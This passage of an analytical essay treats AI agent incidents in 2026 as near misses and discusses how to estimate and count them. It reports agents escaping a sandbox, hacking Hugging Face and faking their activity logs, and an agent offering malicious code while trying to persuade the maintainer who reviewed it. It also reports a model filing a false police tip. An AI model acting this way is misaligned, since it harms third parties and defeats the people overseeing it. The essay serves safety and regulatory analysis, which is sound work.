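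The student's warning gets no credit under the rule for crediting a rescue, because AISI could not count on a stranger to check the code. The maintainer's review is harder to judge. It was a planned safeguard, but it belonged to the project, not to AISI, and there is no sign that anyone had tested how well it would withstand an agent trying to persuade the maintainer. The agent was attacking the safeguard itself, much like the prankster who covers both the camera and the scanner. AISI accepts that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

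AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. That probably prevented further attempts, but the agents had been active since 25 July, and it was the maintainer who rejected the code.

AISI published the incident itself. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, not outside testers, to report incidents, and the runs caused no known harm. The event also may not meet the later US definition of a control incident, which requires an agent to compromise its operator's policies or controls, because AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. An operator that gives vague instructions could similarly argue that its agent broke no rule.

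### The Hugging Face breach

Earlier in July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with its usual filters switched off. Agents left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the activity inside its systems lasted about two and a half days, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

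The breach was an accident because it compromised Hugging Face's security, and it was a near miss only with respect to the wider theft or damage that might have followed. Nobody was hurt, and the published accounts describe no credible way the breach could have injured anyone.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Like the worker in Case B who jumped clear, Hugging Face protected itself. A company with weaker security might have noticed much later, so Hugging Face's response should not lower the grade.

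OpenAI had a warning about six weeks before the breach. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar notes that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May. Nobody escalated the matter. A working near-miss system would have treated the unauthorised communication as a precursor.

At the California hearing on 10 August, an assembly member asked Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services whether anyone had filed a report under SB 53. Snow, who had already said that the AI companies' disclosures were voluntary, replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". His answer was not a formal ruling, but a spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local (2026) that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

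KQED says SB 53 did not apply because the breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason seems less certain. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, and deceiving the developer is the one kind of incident that SB 53 covers even when no harm results. The law excludes tests meant to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. A regulator could perhaps have argued that the exclusion did not apply, though it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. Snow's short answer did not address this point.

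On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the company's failure to secure and monitor its testing "a danger to the public". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

The attorney general and the emergency office were answering different questions. The office considered whether the event met a reporting threshold that depends mostly on outcomes, while the attorney general's lawsuit concerns how dangerous the testing was. OpenAI also wants the threshold changed. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards".

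### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the street named on the page. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

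The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Officials have not explained why it went to spam, so it is hard to say whether a planned safeguard or luck stopped it. The filter counts as a planned safeguard if it reliably catches automated submissions, but the police were lucky if something incidental about this message set it off.

If the tip had got through, the most credible harm would have been wasted police time and perhaps false hope for the victim's family. For an injury to occur, detectives would have had to trust a vague tip that named nobody, connect it with the wrong person, and then hurt him or get hurt themselves during an arrest. That could happen just as easily after any false tip from the public, and neither Anthropic nor the police have described a credible way this one could have led to an injury.

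Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company ended the automated process responsible once it found the tip. The fault apparently remained in place throughout the 72 days, like the scanner that someone disabled for a week. What else the process submitted in that time matters more than this one tip, which the delay did not make more dangerous. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

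The tip seems to have caused none of the harms that would make it reportable in California or the EU. Even if SB 53 had applied, Anthropic would have met the deadline, because the law allows 15 days from discovery and the company told the police after nine. Such a deadline does not shorten the time before discovery, which was 72 days in this case.

| Case | What happened | What stopped it | Near miss for | Path to physical injury |
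|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's runs | An agent offered malicious code to a public project | The maintainer, after a student's warning | Users of the software | None shown |
| Hugging Face | Agents broke in and accessed five datasets | Hugging Face, the victim | A wider breach | None shown |
| Philadelphia | A model sent police a false tip | A spam filter | A misdirected investigation | None shown |

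### Should infrastructure operators count these events?

Companies that run power stations or waterworks should arguably still treat such events as near misses. The agents chose targets that nobody had given them, and the next target might be a machine that can hurt people, such as a pump or a turbine. It would be too late for operators to respond only once an agent had reached one.

Recent attacks on water systems make the concern plausible. An Anthropic employee told the California hearing that intruders had broken into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night in late July, and that similar intrusions had occurred in seven states. The control equipment was directly reachable from the internet. These were ordinary attacks with no known AI involvement, but a capable AI agent could presumably get in the same way.

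This is a good reason to act on the three cases, but it does not make them near misses for a waterworks. To imagine an injury there, an investigator has to change the target and assume that the agent would get past different defences and then do something dangerous with the equipment. If operators record every break-in at another company as a near miss, they will fill their logs with events from which they learn nothing about their own plants.

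A waterworks that reads about Hugging Face should check whether anyone can reach its own controls from the internet. If so, it should record this as a hazardous condition. If an agent later gets into those controls and an engineer disconnects the agent before it changes anything, the waterworks has its own event to grade. The analyst can ask whether the agent was likely to alter the water treatment, whether the alarms would have caught the change, and how many people would have drunk the water.

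### Estimating the probability by rerunning the event

Agents have an advantage over human operators in that a developer can put them back in the same situation and see what they do. Suppose an agent that manages a warehouse's vehicles turns off their speed limit, and a supervisor happens to notice and turns it back on. The developer has saved everything the agent had to work with, including its instructions, the messages it received and the state of its tools. The developer loads these into a sealed simulation of the warehouse and runs the same version of the agent 1,000 times.

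In 37 of those runs, a simulated vehicle hits a simulated worker. The estimated probability of harm is 37 / 1,000, or 3.7%. Chance affects the result, so the developer should also give a range. A common approximation for a 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is 0.037 and n is 1,000, which gives a range of about 2.5% to 4.9%. If the developer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many runs. If none of the 1,000 runs ended in harm, the formula would wrongly give a range of zero width, but the developer could still say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%.

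The result can depend heavily on where the reruns start. If the developer restarts the agent at the beginning of the shift, it may rarely switch off the speed limit. If the reruns start just after the agent has switched it off, many more will end in a collision. Both figures are valid, but they measure different risks. For grading, the second is closer to a conditional probability of harm, because it takes the failure that occurred as given. Publishing only the first will make the event look less serious, so the developer should state where the reruns began.

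The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that all have the same chance of harm. AISI's 122 runs broke both assumptions. Agents misbehaved in 10 of them, or 8%, but this is not a rate from reruns of a saved situation. One agent had left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Some of the 10 runs therefore influenced others, so the true uncertainty is greater than the formula suggests.

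The 8% is also an average across seven models with very different rates, so it describes none of them well. Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, so its rate was about 21%. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, so its rate was about 3%. The remaining five models had 44 runs between them and no such actions.

A larger problem is that the developer cannot rerun people outside the system. The open-source maintainer refused the code once, and nobody can erase his memory and ask him again 1,000 times, with and without the student's warning. Suppose reruns showed that an agent offers malicious code to a project 3.7% of the time, with an interval from 2.5% to 4.9%. If the chance that a maintainer accepts it is 1%, the combined probability is about 0.04%. If the chance is 50%, the combined probability is nearly 2%. The interval covers only the agent's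 behavior, which is easier to measure, and omits this fiftyfold uncertainty about the maintainer.

A developer could ask other maintainers to review similar code, which would give some evidence, though reviewers who know they are in a study may check more carefully. The developer could also use another model to play the maintainer, but this would mostly measure that model's behavior. Traffic engineers can vary a simulated driver's reactions because researchers have timed many real drivers, but there seems to be no comparable data on how people respond to a persuasive agent.

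The agent may also behave differently in a rerun. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and an agent that suspects a simulation might act more recklessly or more carefully. Opening the internet connection to make the rerun realistic is not acceptable, because this would give the agent 1,000 chances to cause the harm the developer is trying to measure.

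Reruns are most useful for comparisons. If the same situation ends in harm in 37 of 1,000 reruns before a change to the agent's instructions and in 4 of 1,000 afterwards, the change probably helped, even if neither figure matches the rate in a real warehouse.

### One fault in many copies

A fault in a language model exists in every copy of the model, so thousands of people may encounter it on the same day, whereas a nurse who misreads a label makes one mistake with one patient. The model's developer has to decide whether to count such a fault as one near miss or thousands.

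Existing counts use different units, including runs, actions, agents and victims, so their totals are not directly comparable. The AI Incident Database treats four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company as a single incident. AISI listed 19 actions but says that they "were not separate incidents", since most came from one sustained line of activity. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is usually described as one breach. California's complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents while telling investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

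Developers should count faults and near misses separately. A fault should have one record however many copies of a model contain it, because one correction can remove it from all of them. Each occasion on which the fault endangered someone is a near miss, which the developer should link to that record. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face contributed to one event, because they attacked the same victim together. If a model gives 400 parents the same wrong dose of paracetamol and all of them catch the error by checking the packet, there is one fault but 400 near misses, because each child could have been poisoned independently of the others.

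The number of near misses matters for the grade. If each parent had a 2% chance of giving the wrong dose, one conversation would look fairly minor, but across 400 families the developer should expect about eight poisoned children. A company that grades one typical conversation and files the rest as duplicates will miss the combined risk.

Many copies of a model also provide better evidence about risk than a single case in which no one was harmed. If the 2% figure were right, the chance that all 400 children would escape harm would be only about 0.03%. A developer that could confirm that every child was unharmed would have good reason to lower its estimate, probably to below 1%. But it would need to ask the families, because parents may not connect an illness with a model's response, which makes an absence of complaints much weaker evidence.

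When a fault occurs many times, most instances may endanger nobody. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was missing from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The gap was one hazardous condition, not 133 million near misses. A conversation would be a near miss only if a contractor had received dangerous help that they could have used and might have wanted to use.

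Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. It could conclude this from a single fault that its own checks had missed, and the argument would have been much the same with only one million chats.
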